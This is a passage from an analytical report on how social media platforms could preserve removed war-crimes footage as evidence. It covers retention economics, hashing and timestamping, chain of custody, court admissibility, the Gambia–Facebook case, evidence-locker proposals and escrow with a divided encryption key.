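The decision for a single file comes down to a comparison. Let p be the chance that the file will matter to someone during the period, and L the loss if it matters and no longer exists. Destroying the file costs p × L on average. Keeping it costs C, the storage and staff time, plus R, the average harm from holding it, such as a leak that exposes a witness. The platform should keep the file if:

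p × L > C + R

Storing one video for ten years on the same imaginary platform costs about a quarter of a cent. A lost piece of evidence is surely worth more than $1,000, but that figure is enough for a rough estimate. If storage were the only cost, the video would be worth keeping even for a one in 400,000 chance that it mattered.

Now suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance that keeping the video does $100,000 worth of harm. The expected harm, R, is then $1, about 400 times the cost of storage, and the break-even chance rises to about one in 1,000. A file that the selector picked has a one in 13 chance of being evidence, so it is well worth keeping, while a rejected file, with a chance of about one in 950, barely qualifies. Halving the risk of harm, perhaps by tightening access, would strengthen the case for keeping rejected files far more than any fall in storage prices.

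The formula treats each file separately, but one intruder might copy the whole store, so R is an average over many uneventful years and one very bad one. The formula also assumes that an investigator can find the file. If the quarantine has no index of dates, places and languages, L hardly matters, because keeping the file won't prevent the loss.

Estimates of p and L need only be good enough to sort whole classes of material. Nobody can estimate either one precisely for a single video of a street in Omdurman. A platform that keeps a class by mistake can still destroy it later.

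### Where the selector fails

A recall of 80% is an average, and it can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 pieces of evidence are in languages and from conflicts that the model handles well, and it recognises 90% of them but only 40% of the other 1,000. Overall recall is still 80%, but 600 of the 1,000 pieces the platform loses come from the smaller group, which makes up only a fifth of the evidence.

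A model that does badly in one language, as Meta's terrorism-detection software did in Arabic, will send more legitimate footage into quarantine. If the company builds its selector from the same model, the selector will also fail to recognise what that footage shows, so places where the language is spoken are likely to lose out twice. It would be safer to select footage with a different model, or to have people who speak the language do it.

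Clustered errors also remove the protection of having several witnesses. If five people film the same attack and the selector misses each video independently with a chance of 20%, it misses all five only about once in 3,000 attacks. If it misses them because it doesn't recognize the local word for a barrel bomb, it may miss all five every time. Average recall would be the same in both cases, but in the second the platform would destroy every video of some attacks.

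To detect this, the company has to measure recall separately for each language and conflict. The ten finds in the 1% sample are too few to divide up. Reviewers could instead watch several thousand rejected files from each war zone, and fewer from places where the selector has a good record. The company can then lower the threshold wherever recall is poor, which only takes more storage. If it has no reviewers for a language, it can't measure recall and should keep everything in that language until it finds reviewers.

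### How long the period should be

War-crimes trials give some idea of how long evidence may have to last.

| Case | Crime | Conviction | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haisam Omar Sakhanh, execution of Syrian soldiers (Sweden) | 2012 | 2017 | 5 |
| Islamic State member, genocide against Yazidis (Frankfurt) | 2015 | 2021 | 6 |
| Three men, downing of Flight MH17 (Netherlands) | 2014 | 2022 | 8 |
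| Ali Kushayb, militia leader in Darfur (ICC) | 2003–04 | 2025 | 21 |

Platforms need to keep files for less time than these delays suggest, because a file only has to survive until somebody places a hold on it. Investigators began work on MH17 within weeks. But the first request can come late. The coalition's video of the strike on Bassim Razzo's house had been online for 14 months when a journalist asked about it. If a platform had removed the video the day it went up and kept a copy for one year, the copy would have been gone before the journalist asked.

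A company can measure how late requests come by checking its own records for the age of each post when the first request for it arrived. It must include requests that it couldn't meet because the file was gone, since these are often the late ones. The figures will still be too low if it deletes files quickly, because investigators who know that a company erases files after 90 days stop asking for older ones. One remedy is to keep everything from a single conflict for several years and record when the requests come.

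Suppose the records showed that 30% of first requests came within 180 days and 95% within ten years, and that investigators eventually wanted all 5,000 pieces of evidence in the earlier example. Keeping everything for 180 days would meet 1,500 of these requests. Selecting files on the first day and keeping those for ten years would meet 3,800. Doing both would meet 4,100, because files the selector missed would still be available for the first 180 days. Keeping everything for ten years would meet 4,750 but need about nine times as much storage as the combined policy.

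The rule for a single file can also be used to decide when to stop keeping it. At each review, p becomes the chance that the first request for the file will arrive before the next review. For most material this chance falls with time, and the file can be deleted once p × L drops below the cost and risk of holding it until the next review.

For some wars, the chance that a prosecutor will ask for footage does not fall as the footage ages. Syria's government barred UN investigators from the sites of chemical attacks, and Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until December 2024, more than 13 years after the uprising began. A prosecutor who could not reach witnesses or suspects in 2014 had less reason to ask for footage then than after the government fell. A fixed retention period that starts at upload would end while the people responsible were still in office, and the platform would destroy more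 evidence the longer they stayed.

The schedule above therefore starts the retention period for listed conflicts when the conflict ends, which is the kind of "specified event" that NARA's definition allows. The company should not decide alone when a conflict has ended, because an early date saves it money. If the panel that approves the schedule chose the fall of Assad as the end of the Syrian war, a video that YouTube removed from an Aleppo channel in 2013 would be kept until at least December 2034.

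## Keeping a copy that a court or historian can trust

Suppose a platform keeps a removed video from Aleppo, and a prosecutor asks for it in 2034. The defence can fairly ask whether this is the file somebody uploaded in 2013, who has had access to it since, and whether it shows Aleppo. The platform needs records to answer each question, and it has to start making them when the file arrives.

Lawyers and archivists mean different things by an "authentic" copy. For a court, evidence is authentic if it "is what it professes to be in origin or authorship", a definition from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia quoted in *Lessons from and for Syria* (Bienfait, 2025). Archivists use the word for a file that has not changed since they collected it, according to the UN human rights office's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (OHCHR, 2020). An unaltered copy of a staged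 video is therefore authentic to an archivist but not to a court.

### Showing that the file has not changed

A platform should compute a cryptographic hash of the original upload as soon as the file arrives. The common SHA-256 algorithm turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Anyone who has the file later can repeat the calculation, and if the result matches, the file is unchanged. In a collection of 30 million files, the chance that any two different ones share a SHA-256 hash by accident is about 4 in 10⁶³.

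MD5 and perceptual hashes are less suitable. Researchers have known since 2004 how to build two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a forger could prepare an innocent version and a doctored one together and swap them later. MD5 still detects accidental damage. Perceptual hashes can't show that a file is unaltered, because they can stay the same when a small detail changes, such as the insignia on a soldier's sleeve.

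A hash cannot show what happened before someone computed it. Mehandru and Koenig, in *ICTs, Social Media, & the Future of Human Rights*, list the common problems with online footage: staging, technical manipulation, and misattribution, where people recycle old material with the wrong date or place. If any of these happened before the upload, the misleading video will still match its hash.

A hash also gives little protection against an insider who can replace both the file and the stored hash. A trusted timestamp makes this much harder. The platform sends the hash, but not the video, to an outside service, which adds the current time and signs the result. The signature proves that a file with that hash existed by that time. Someone who alters the video in 2030 can compute a new hash, but can't get a 2026 signature for it without the service's help or its signing key. The timestamp doesn't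 show when the video was filmed, since a clip from 2013 can get its first timestamp in 2026.

A platform that removes two million videos a day can cover them all with a single timestamp. It combines the videos' hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains, which it sends to the timestamping service. Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle tree. To prove later that one video was in that day's batch, the platform supplies the 21 other hashes needed to recalculate the final one, less than 700 bytes in total. The proof still works after the platform has destroyed every other video in the batch, because it needs only their hashes.

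Stored files can also decay as disks and tapes wear out. OHCHR recommends regular fixity checks, in which the archive recomputes the hashes of a random sample of files and compares them with the original hashes. If one file in 1,000 is damaged, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one damaged file. But if someone has altered one file in a million, the same sample has only a 0.3% chance of including it. The platform should therefore also check each file when placing a hold on it and again before handing out a copy.

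A failed check shows that the file changed, but not who changed it or how to repair it. The archive needs another copy to repair the file. OHCHR repeats the usual advice to keep at least three copies on at least two types of storage, with one in a different place. These copies protect against fires and broken disks, but if a program synchronises them automatically, a malicious edit will soon reach all of them. An independent replica needs its own administrators and should accept new files but not changes to old ones. If two copies differ, the timestamped hash shows which one is intact.

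An archive should hash the stored files of a web page rather than the page as displayed. A page consists of many files, and the software that displays an archived page may assemble them slightly differently each time, so the hash of the displayed page can change even when the stored files have not.

### Recording who handled it

The chain of custody for a removed video should begin when the platform's server receives it. The log should then record when the software hid the video, when it entered quarantine, which employees opened it and when somebody exported a copy. The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* explains that the ICC's technical protocol for digital evidence requires this history in chronological order, along with the identity of the source and details of the original author and recipient. A platform could design its log from the start to export those fields.

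The platform can make the log harder to falsify by including in each entry a hash of the entry before it. If someone deletes an entry from the middle, the hash in the next entry will no longer match the entry before it. An administrator could still rewrite everything from that point on, so the platform should regularly get an outside timestamp for the latest entry.

Even an intact log records only what people did through the system. If an employee films the screen with a phone, the log records only that the employee viewed the file. And if three people share a password, the log can't show which of them opened it.

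OHCHR recommends keeping the evidentiary copy untouched and doing all analysis on a working copy, if possible in separate storage. On a platform, the reviewers who sample batches due for destruction can watch playback versions instead of opening the originals. OHCHR also warns of problems in court if an organisation deletes part of a collection without recording what it deleted, who did so, when and why. A defence lawyer could argue that the missing clips would have cleared the accused. The platform can't disprove this after destroying the clips, but it can show that it followed a schedule written before anyone knew about the case.

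### The Berkeley Protocol's requirements

OHCHR wrote the protocol with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, for investigators who collect public material online. OHCHR issued the final edition in 2022. As a minimum for court, the 2020 version asks investigators to capture the web address, the page's source code and an image of the full page with the date and time. Good practice also includes:

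- the video or picture as a separate file, with any metadata embedded in it
- comments and account details that help people understand it
- the collector's name, the IP address of the machine and any false identity used to reach the page
- the time of collection, from a synchronised clock
- a hash computed at the moment of collection.

After collecting a file, the archive has to preserve six properties. The file must stay unchanged (authenticity) and retrievable, with the legal right to use it (availability). It needs a unique identifier (identity), and its bits must remain intact (persistence). Software must still be able to open it (renderability), and its intended users must be able to understand it (understandability).

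A platform can meet most of these requirements more easily than an outsider, since it already has the data behind the page. It should still save an image of the page as the public saw it, because a judge can read that more easily than database rows.

To protect privacy, OHCHR wants investigators to decide that an item is relevant before they collect it, which seems to conflict with a quarantine that keeps everything. But the protocol also tells them to capture the best available version of an item that is likely to disappear, without waiting for full verification. A platform that quarantines a post isn't collecting anything new, though it still needs a reason for how long it keeps the post.

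### What enters, what is stored and what is handed out

The Open Archival Information System (OAIS) is a standard description of what an archive does. Space agencies began developing it in the 1990s to keep mission data usable, and national libraries and archives later adopted it. The model distinguishes between the package an archive receives, the package it stores and the package it gives to a user. Dublin Core's *Open Archival Information System* explains that the model does not prescribe any software.

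ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025), the current edition of the model, applies it to temporary stores as well, because their operators often discover that some of the material needs long-term preservation. The model can therefore apply to a moderation quarantine, even though the platform expects to destroy most of its contents.

The package sent to the quarantine system for a removed video contains the original upload, the data about the post and the record of its removal. The quarantine system should check that everything has arrived, recompute the hash and return a receipt. If the moderation system sends 1,000 packages and gets 998 receipts, staff can find the missing two while the platform still has the files.

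The stored package adds what people will need to interpret and trust the video. CCSDS, the space-agency committee that developed the model, divides the preservation information into five kinds (CCSDS, 2020).

| Kind of information | What it covers | Example for a removed video |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Where the item came from and who has held or processed it | Upload record and custody log |
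| Context | How it relates to other material | Caption, comments and other videos of the same attack |
| Reference | How to identify it | Post identifier and web address |
| Fixity | How to detect undocumented changes | Hash, timestamp and results of past checks |
| Access rights | Who may use it and on what terms | Holds, retention class and legal restrictions |

The package also needs representation information, the model's term for information that explains how to read the data. For example, 23:30 Coordinated Universal Time is already the next day in Syria. If the platform stores a video's upload time without the time zone, a lawyer may put the upload on the wrong day.

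The platform should then give a prosecutor an exact copy of the original, its hash and timestamp, the relevant part of the custody log, and the name of an employee who can explain how the system works. If the platform blurs bystanders or removes commenters' details, it should do so in a separate, labelled version, which may be all a historian needs.

The model also includes planning for obsolete formats. That hardly matters for a file due for destruction after 180 days, but over ten years or more the platform may have to convert old videos so that current software can play them. It should keep the original as well, because the converted file will have a different hash.

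### How Mnemonic does it

Mnemonic, the parent organisation of the Syrian Archive, already does much of this from outside the platforms. Mnemonic (2026) reports holding over 30 million digital records from Syria, Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen and Iran, equivalent to more than 100 years of video.

The Syrian Archive starts by choosing sources, including journalists, rescue workers, hospitals and human rights groups. Its researchers look at how long each source has been reporting, whether its videos come from a consistent place, and whether it posts its own footage or other people's. Software then downloads the material before anyone verifies it, because the platform might remove it in the meantime. It saves the web page and a screenshot, computes MD5 and SHA-256 hashes, and gets a timestamp from an outside company, Enigio. The archive backs up the files on servers in several parts of the world.

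Next, the software converts the material to a standard format, keeps the original, and extracts metadata and still frames. Image-recognition tools can flag objects such as cluster munitions. Researchers then check who published a video and where and when it was filmed. They compare buildings, minarets and mountains with satellite images, listen for regional accents, and look for other reports of the same incident. The people who help verify footage are not the ones who supplied it, so that sources don't confirm their own material. For air strikes, the team also checks flight observers' records.

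The Syrian Archive gives undated totals of 3,578,591 videos preserved, 650,000 processed and 8,249 verified, or about one verified for every 434 preserved. The low share is acceptable because verification takes skilled people a long time, and they can do it years later when an investigator needs a particular incident. But nobody can obtain a timestamp for an earlier date. A platform should likewise hash and timestamp everything as soon as it removes it, and leave verification until somebody asks.

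### What only the platform can record

The Syrian Archive usually knows who uploaded a video but not who filmed it, which it tries to establish only for priority cases. When someone sends it a video directly, it can use the embedded date, but material from social media has often lost that data in conversion. The platform has much better records of the upload, as the table shows, but it usually knows less about the people involved.

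| What a court may want to know | Outside archive | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| What did the uploader send? | Usually a converted playback copy | The original file, with any camera data still in it |
| When did it arrive? | The date shown on the page | The server's record of the upload |
| Whose account was it? | The public name | Contact details, log-in times and IP addresses |
| Had anyone posted it before? | The earliest copy the archive has found | Matches among earlier uploads, including removed ones |
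| Why did it disappear? | An error message | The rule, the classifier's score and the time of removal |
| Is the source reliable? | Sometimes years of contact and a record of past reporting | Mostly the account's posting history |

Searching earlier uploads is especially useful for detecting misattribution. If someone presents a clip as last week's strike in Sudan and the platform has a perceptual match from Aleppo in 2013, the claim is false. OHCHR points out that an outside investigator can refer only to the first copy found online, because someone may have removed an earlier one or shared it privately. A platform can see more, but not what people sent through other companies' services, so even its earliest upload may not be the first copy.

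Platforms could also help verify the copies that outside archives hold. An archive's copy is of the playback version, so its hash won't match the platform's hash of the original. If the platform also records the hash of every playback version it makes, it can confirm years later which post and original the archive's copy came from. It could do this even after destroying its own files, as long as it keeps the hashes in the tombstone. The archive would need to keep the files exactly as it received them, because some download tools combine separate sound and picture files into a new file with a new hash.

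### How courts treat saved copies

Material that police did not collect can still be important at trial. In June 2025 a Frankfurt court convicted Alaa M. of crimes against humanity and war crimes in Syrian medical and military facilities. The evidence included photographs that a defector known as Caesar had smuggled out of Syria. A month earlier, a Paris court had convicted Majdi N., a former spokesman for the armed group Jaysh al-Islam, of complicity in conscripting minors. A lawyer for the civil parties had questioned him about a July 2015 video of children making weapons for the group. Mnemonic says it contributed to the French arrest warrants for Bashar al-Assad and three other senior officials.

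None of the rulings that Bienfait describes rejected a video because an outsider had saved it. In the case of the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, ICC judges refused a video because prosecutors could not give the date and time it was filmed. The judges held that an item "cannot be admitted" without proof of relevance and probative value, including authenticity. A hash would not have helped, but an original file with the camera's clock data might have, as might an upload record showing the latest date the video could have been filmed.

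Courts accept different kinds of evidence that material is authentic. Dutch prosecutors must provide a statement, signed by a police officer, about how investigators collected and preserved the material. In one Swedish case, the National Forensic Centre examined Facebook pictures and concluded that nobody had manipulated them. The ICC has used expert reports on Facebook videos, as in the al-Werfalli case, and has used satellite images to confirm a location. But the ICC has no authoritative list of requirements, so a platform that follows the whole Berkeley Protocol still can't guarantee that judges will admit its files or give them much weight.

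ICC Forum's *The OTP and ICC Can Take Advantage of Open Source Evidence*, a 2020 comment by Jay Aronson and Enrique Piracés, urges the court and its Office of the Prosecutor (OTP) to make more use of outside collections. Both men advised the court on technology, and Piracés created a widely used preservation system, so they knew the subject well but were not neutral. They also point out that when investigators save as much as they can before it disappears, lawyers have to review all of it and disclose their findings to the defence. Good labels and an index therefore matter as well as hashes, because a platform that sends a prosecutor 100,000 unsorted videos may delay the case.

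### When anyone can call a video fake

Generative AI has made it easier to fake evidence and to dismiss real evidence. After Assad fell, a video that seemed to show underground cells in Syria's Saydnaya prison turned out to be AI-generated. Defence lawyers have also become more willing to challenge digital evidence. In the ICC case against Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona and Alfred Yekatom, the defence suggested that Facebook material was "fake news".

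*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, a 2026 article by Rigot and Mahsa Alimardani for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the aftermath of US strikes that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed that the photograph was real, but by then the victims' families had already had to defend it.

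In another of the article's examples, Bluesky users accused Saeed Ismail, a young man raising money for food in Gaza, of being an AI creation because the embroidered English on his blanket was garbled. This was poor evidence, since cheap textiles often have misspelled English on them, but he spent hours arguing that he existed. These cases show that a false accusation takes almost no work to make and a lot to rebut, though they don't show how often people wrongly dismiss real footage.

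This gives people who deny real events an advantage that researchers call the "liar's dividend". Starling Lab's *Preserving History in the Age of AI* describes one attempt to counter it by attaching authenticated records to photojournalist Christopher Morris's pictures from Panama.

Old timestamps are particularly strong evidence against such denials. No software in 2018 could generate a convincing video of a bombed street from scratch, so if an archive timestamped a video that year, nobody can plausibly say that a modern AI model made it. A first timestamp in 2026 would not rule that out. Platforms have held original uploads from Syria for more than a decade, and they should timestamp what remains before video generators improve further.

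A timestamp can't rule out that new footage was made with AI, but the upload record can make fabrication much less likely. Suppose five accounts with long histories upload different views of a strike within ten minutes, and the smoke, damage and shadows agree. A forger would have had to produce all five before most of the details were public. The original files may also contain camera data for an expert to compare, although a forger can edit that too. If an official reposts somebody else's photograph, as may have happened with the Minab graves, the upload record shows when the official posted it, not when the photographer took it.

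Some apps start the record when a person presses the shutter. Bienfait recommends one she works for, eyeWitness to Atrocities, from the International Bar Association. It records the time and place, computes a digital fingerprint and stores the footage on a secure server. Mehandru and Koenig say it takes the time and place from three different sources. The record covers the time between filming and uploading, but only for people who installed the app beforehand. The app also can't detect whether the camera was pointing at a real street or at a screen showing a fake one.

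Platforms increasingly have to decide whether to remove videos as AI-generated, and they will sometimes be wrong. They should keep the videos they remove for longer than the 30 days they keep spam. If a war video is real, its owner may need months to prove it, and the original upload may be the best evidence. If it is fake, investigators can use the stored copy to recognise it when somebody submits it as evidence years later.

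## Who holds removed material and who may open it

The company that removed a war video usually has the original upload and the best record of where it came from, but it may have no duty to keep them and no right to hand them over. In *preservation escrow*, somebody holds removed material under fixed rules about who may open it and when. People who work on war crimes often call the store an evidence locker. Its rules have to cover access as well as storage, because investigators can fail to get material even when a company has kept it.

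### The Gambia's request to Facebook

In August 2018 Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages linked to Myanmar's military. Almost 12 million people had followed them. A year earlier the army had driven more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. Facebook said it was preserving data from the accounts and pages, including their content.

In November 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar for genocide at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states. A genocide claim requires proof of intent, and officers' private messages might have helped provide it. But the ICJ can't order an American company to produce anything. The Gambia therefore applied to a federal court in Washington in June 2020, under a US law that lets judges order people to provide evidence for foreign and international tribunals.

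Facebook objected that the request was too broad and that the Stored Communications Act forbade disclosure. Twitter had cited the same act to Human Rights Watch. The act bars companies that carry messages for the public from revealing the contents of those messages. It has a few exceptions, such as a warrant or the user's consent, but none for a lawsuit by a foreign state.

In September 2021, Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui ruled for The Gambia. The act protects backup copies, and Faruqui reasoned that once Facebook had permanently taken an account off its service, the stored data no longer backed anything up. In December, District Judge James Boasberg overruled this and held that the act still protected the users' private communications. If Faruqui's interpretation had stood, private messages in an American company's quarantine could have lost their protection as soon as the company closed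 the account. That would have helped anyone with a subpoena, not just The Gambia. Public posts are less of a problem, because courts have generally treated public posting as consent to disclosure.

The Blavatnik School of Government's *Mass Atrocities in the Digital Age* notes that most international justice bodies cannot compel companies to preserve or disclose content. They depend on quick cooperation from the country where the company is based. The ICC can require help from its member states, which do not include the United States.

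National prosecutors have ways to obtain data that the ICJ, the ICC and UN investigators can't use themselves. Britain and Australia have agreements that let their authorities send orders directly to American companies. Under EU rules that began to apply in August 2026, a prosecutor in one member state can order a company's office in another to produce data, normally within ten days, or to preserve it for 60 days, which can be extended by 30.

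### Laws that already pair removal with preservation

US law requires a platform that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit with legal authority to receive it. The platform must then keep the material for a year. The period was 90 days until the REPORT Act extended it in May 2024. The table compares this with the EU regulation on terrorist content.

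| | Child abuse material (US) | Terrorist content (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the period | The company's report to NCMEC | Removal under an official order, or under measures the regulation requires of platforms exposed to such content |
| How long the company must keep it | One year | Six months |
| Extension | The company may keep it longer to combat child exploitation | An authority or court may require longer for a pending challenge |
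| Who else receives it | NCMEC, which passes reports to police | Nobody automatically, though the company must alert the authorities to an imminent threat to life |

Neither law covers a video of a massacre that a platform removes under its own rule against graphic violence. The EU regulation also doesn't cover terrorist content that a platform removes purely under its own terms.

NCMEC received 20.5 million reports in 2024, so a non-profit can handle referrals on this scale. But the American system would be hard to copy for evidence of atrocities. A trained reviewer can usually recognise an image of child abuse, which is illegal in itself, whereas a video of a damaged street may be evidence only because of where and when somebody filmed it. A law could avoid this problem by listing events instead of types of content, and requiring platforms to preserve all the material from a listed war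 that they remove.

Forcing platforms to hand over material would also change the archive's legal position. In 2016 a US appeals court held that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children was a governmental entity when it opened a suspect's emails, so the constitutional limits on searches applied. If Congress required platforms to send war footage to a private archive, defendants could argue that the archive's staff needed a warrant to watch it.

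### The evidence-locker proposals

After its 2020 audit of dead links, Human Rights Watch asked platforms, archivists, investigators and others to design an independent body that would preserve removed content and give researchers and investigators access to it, within the limits of human rights and data protection law. It pointed to NCMEC as a precedent. Majalla's *Big Tech Can Help Bring War Criminals to Justice* also argues for "freestanding repositories", so that companies can take down harmful content without destroying evidence.

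*Digital Lockers*, a 2021 report from the Human Rights Center at Berkeley, discusses archives that the law compels companies to supply (such as NCMEC), archives that companies supply voluntarily, archives that collect material themselves (such as the Syrian Archive), and combinations of these. An archive that collects for itself needs nobody's permission, but it can't save a clip that software blocks at upload. A voluntary arrangement could include those clips and start without new legislation, but the company could end it. Only legal compulsion gives an archive a right to the files. Coda Story warns that it won't be easy to build a large repository and then extend it to other conflicts.

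In March 2022 the center began the Oxford project with the university and the International Bar Association. The partners planned to advise companies on storing and disclosing content, and to study whether a new legal mechanism could let an international investigation compel companies directly. Such a mechanism would address The Gambia's problem, which a locker can't solve if the law forbids the company to put material in it or open it. The project's page still lists the partners' joint report as an intended outcome.

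### Four possible holders

| Holder | Custody | Who may open a file | Funding | Legal exposure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | The original stays in the company's quarantine | Company staff, under company policy or a legal order | The company | Privacy law and orders in every country where it operates | It can change the policy at any time |
| An independent non-profit | The platform sends a copy | The non-profit's staff, under published rules | Grants or a levy on platforms | Subpoenas, lawsuits and sanctions in its home country | It can run out of money |
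| An international body | The platform sends a copy | Its investigators, and courts that meet its conditions | Member states | Usually immune from national courts | Member states can close it |
| Several holders acting together | Each of several holders keeps an encrypted copy and part of the key | Nobody alone | Shared | Each holder's national law | It is slow, and staff can't search sealed files |

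It is easiest to start with the platform storing what it removes, because nothing has to move and the company already has the account records. But the company has a conflict of interest, since removed posts can show what it failed to stop. Rohingya refugees sued Facebook's parent company in 2021 over its role in the violence against them in Myanmar. A company in that position shouldn't be the only one deciding which posts from there to keep.

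A non-profit has no such stake, but US law may prevent an American platform from sending it private material. The Stored Communications Act has an exception for reports to NCMEC but none for a war-crimes archive. Until Congress adds one, a US platform could safely send little more than public posts. Sending files to the archive might also weaken their legal protection, because the act binds communications companies and the archive might not count as one. A litigant could then use an ordinary subpoena to get the kind of material from the archive that The Gambia could not get from Facebook.

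UN bodies have better legal protection. A 1946 convention makes the UN's archives inviolable, so courts in countries that have joined the convention can't order a search of them. The UN has set up bodies to collect evidence of crimes in Syria and Myanmar, and both decline to share it for trials that could end in a death sentence. But each covers only one country, and an evidence locker that opens after the UN has agreed on a mandate will miss the first months of a war. A mandate can also end early. The UN team investigating Islamic State's crimes in Iraq closed in September 2024 at the Iraqi government's request, before the trials that were meant to use much of its evidence.

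### What Meta has agreed to do

Meta, for example, stores potential war-crimes evidence itself. It developed this arrangement partly under pressure from its Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on individual posts but can only make recommendations about policy.

The Oversight Board's *Armenian prisoners of war video* (2023) concerns a clip posted to Facebook in October 2022. It appears to show Azerbaijani soldiers pulling injured Armenians from rubble while somebody shouts abuse at them. Fewer than 100 people had viewed it, and nobody had reported it. Meta's security team found it only after seeing the same video on Twitter.

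The Geneva Conventions protect prisoners of war from "public curiosity", and Meta's rules forbid posts that identify them. Meta nevertheless left the clip up behind a warning screen, because it might show war crimes and because campaigners were using such videos to press Azerbaijan to stop the abuse. The board agreed in June 2023. This conflict between prisoners' dignity and the need for evidence is a good argument for escrow, which can hide a prisoner's face from the public while letting a prosecutor see it.

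Organisations that work with such evidence had sent comments. TRIAL International's *How Meta should approach preserving content depicting potential war crimes* (2023) stressed both current and future investigations. Other organisations pointed out that footage can identify victims as well as perpetrators.

The board recommended that Meta preserve evidence of atrocities and, where appropriate, share it with the authorities. It wanted a protocol covering when preservation starts and ends, how long it lasts, who can request it and how Meta protects users' rights. It would consider this recommendation implemented once Meta showed it the updated internal documents. The board separately recommended that Meta publish the protocol.

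In August 2023 Meta rated the main recommendation "implementing in part" and committed to "a consistent approach for retaining potential evidence of atrocity crimes". It rated publication "assessing feasibility - long term". It also said it had disclosed extensive information to the UN's investigative body for Myanmar, so a company can share a lot with international investigators when it chooses to.

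A month after Turner's August 2024 announcement that the approach was ready, Meta marked BSR's related recommendation as "Complete". Meta uses that label for recommendations it has fully or partly implemented and won't publish further updates on. BSR intended the recommendation to help victims, but the system Meta describes takes requests from international courts and accountability bodies, not from survivors seeking compensation.

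Meta's progress report for the second half of 2025 has 89 entries on the board's recommendations, but none comes from the prisoners of war case. The public record doesn't show whether the board received the internal documents or whether Meta decided against publishing the protocol. Meta could let outsiders judge the system without exposing any investigation by reporting how many requests it received each year, how many it granted and how many items it kept as a result.

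### Dividing the key

An escrow can prevent any single holder from opening a file. Software encrypts each file with its own random key, then splits the key into shares so that, for example, any three of five holders can rebuild it. Adi Shamir published this method of splitting a key in 1979.

The simplest version requires two holders. The software treats the key as a number, marks it on the vertical axis of a graph and draws a line with a random slope through that point. Each holder gets the coordinates of a different point on the line. Two points are enough to draw the line and read off the key. A line through just one point could cross the axis anywhere, so a single holder learns nothing about the key. To require three holders, the software uses a parabola, which takes three points to fix. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, so that holders with too few points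 can't rule out any key.

A share takes about 32 bytes, so if a platform removes two million videos a day, each holder would store only about 64 megabytes of shares daily.

The number of holders matters less than how many of them must agree to open the material. The table assumes that, over ten years, each holder has a 10% chance of losing its shares and a separate 10% chance of misusing them or letting an intruder get them.

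| Shares needed | Chance that nobody can open the files | Chance that somebody opens them improperly |
|---|---|---|
| One holder has the whole key | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two | 19% | 1% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 41% | 0.001% |

Requiring every holder to agree before the files can be opened keeps them very secret, but they would probably not last long enough for a late trial. Requiring three of five holders to agree works well for both secrecy and survival, provided the holders fail independently. Five universities in one country would not fail independently, because one law or court order could reach them all.

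If any k of n holders can open a file, no country should have more than k − 1 of them, or its government could force them to open it. No country should have more than n − k either, or its government could keep the file shut by forbidding them to help. If any three of five holders can open the file, both limits are two, so the holders must come from at least three countries. Close allies that are likely to act together should count as one country.

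Dividing the encryption key doesn't protect the video from deletion, so at least two holders in different countries need a full encrypted copy. The platform handles the whole key when it encrypts the video, and the other parties have to trust it to erase the key afterwards. Outside auditors can check the software, but they can't prove that nobody kept a copy of the key.

Sealing files also makes them harder to find. Staff can't search encrypted video, so they need an index of dates, places, languages and perceptual hashes made before encryption. Improving that index with a better model in 2030 would require opening every file. The platform should therefore wait to seal the files until after the 180-day selection described earlier, when most appeals should be over and it will know more about what the footage shows.

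### Cost, misuse and attack

Storage is a small part of the escrow's cost. In the earlier example of a platform that removes a million videos a day, storage under the combined policy came to $8,000 a month, so two copies would cost $192,000 a year. Employing 20 people at $100,000 each to handle requests, index footage and check files would bring the total to about $2.2 million a year, which an endowment of $55 million could cover by paying out 4% annually. A large platform could afford that alone, but a non-profit that depends on three-year grants could not promise to keep anything for ten years. A levy on platforms would provide steadier funding. It should be based on their revenue or number of users, because a charge per file would reward them for sending fewer files.

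Misuse by governments is a more serious objection. A video of soldiers firing on a protest also shows the protesters, and the government that sent the soldiers may ask for it on the pretext of investigating terrorism. The escrow holder can refuse requests that don't concern a listed international crime, and withhold uploaders' identities unless a requester shows a separate need for them. But these rules won't stop a government that can jail the holder's staff. Only dividing the key between countries helps then, and only if the platform has erased its own readable copy. Where a government is likely to hunt for witnesses and the footage adds little to what other archives already have, the safest choice may be not to keep it.

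An archive of the worst footage from every war would also attract intelligence services and criminals. An intruder who copied the encrypted files could not read them without three holders' shares. The index is more exposed because staff have to use it every day, and an entry such as "filmed from a third-floor window, woman's voice" could lead soldiers to a witness. The escrow should keep the index on a separate system, leave out account names and limit how many entries one person can view in a day. These measures reduce the risk, but a leak could still get somebody killed.

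Sanctions can stop a holder from working even if its files are safe. The three Palestinian groups lost their YouTube channels this way. In February 2025 the United States also imposed sanctions on the ICC's prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that he had lost access to a Microsoft email account, though Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. An escrow run by one American non-profit might be unable to respond to requests from the court that needs it most. Moving the non-profit to another country would only expose it to a different government. Having holders in several countries is better, as long as they don't all rent storage from the same American company.

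### One request, from filing to release

In a hypothetical escrow, any three of five holders can together open a file. Two holders are in the United States, and the others are in Germany, Canada and Kenya. A small office in Berlin runs the index but has no shares. An ICC investigator wants removed videos of killings at a hospital in El Fasher, Darfur, in late October 2025. The ICC has jurisdiction because the UN Security Council referred Darfur to it in 2005.

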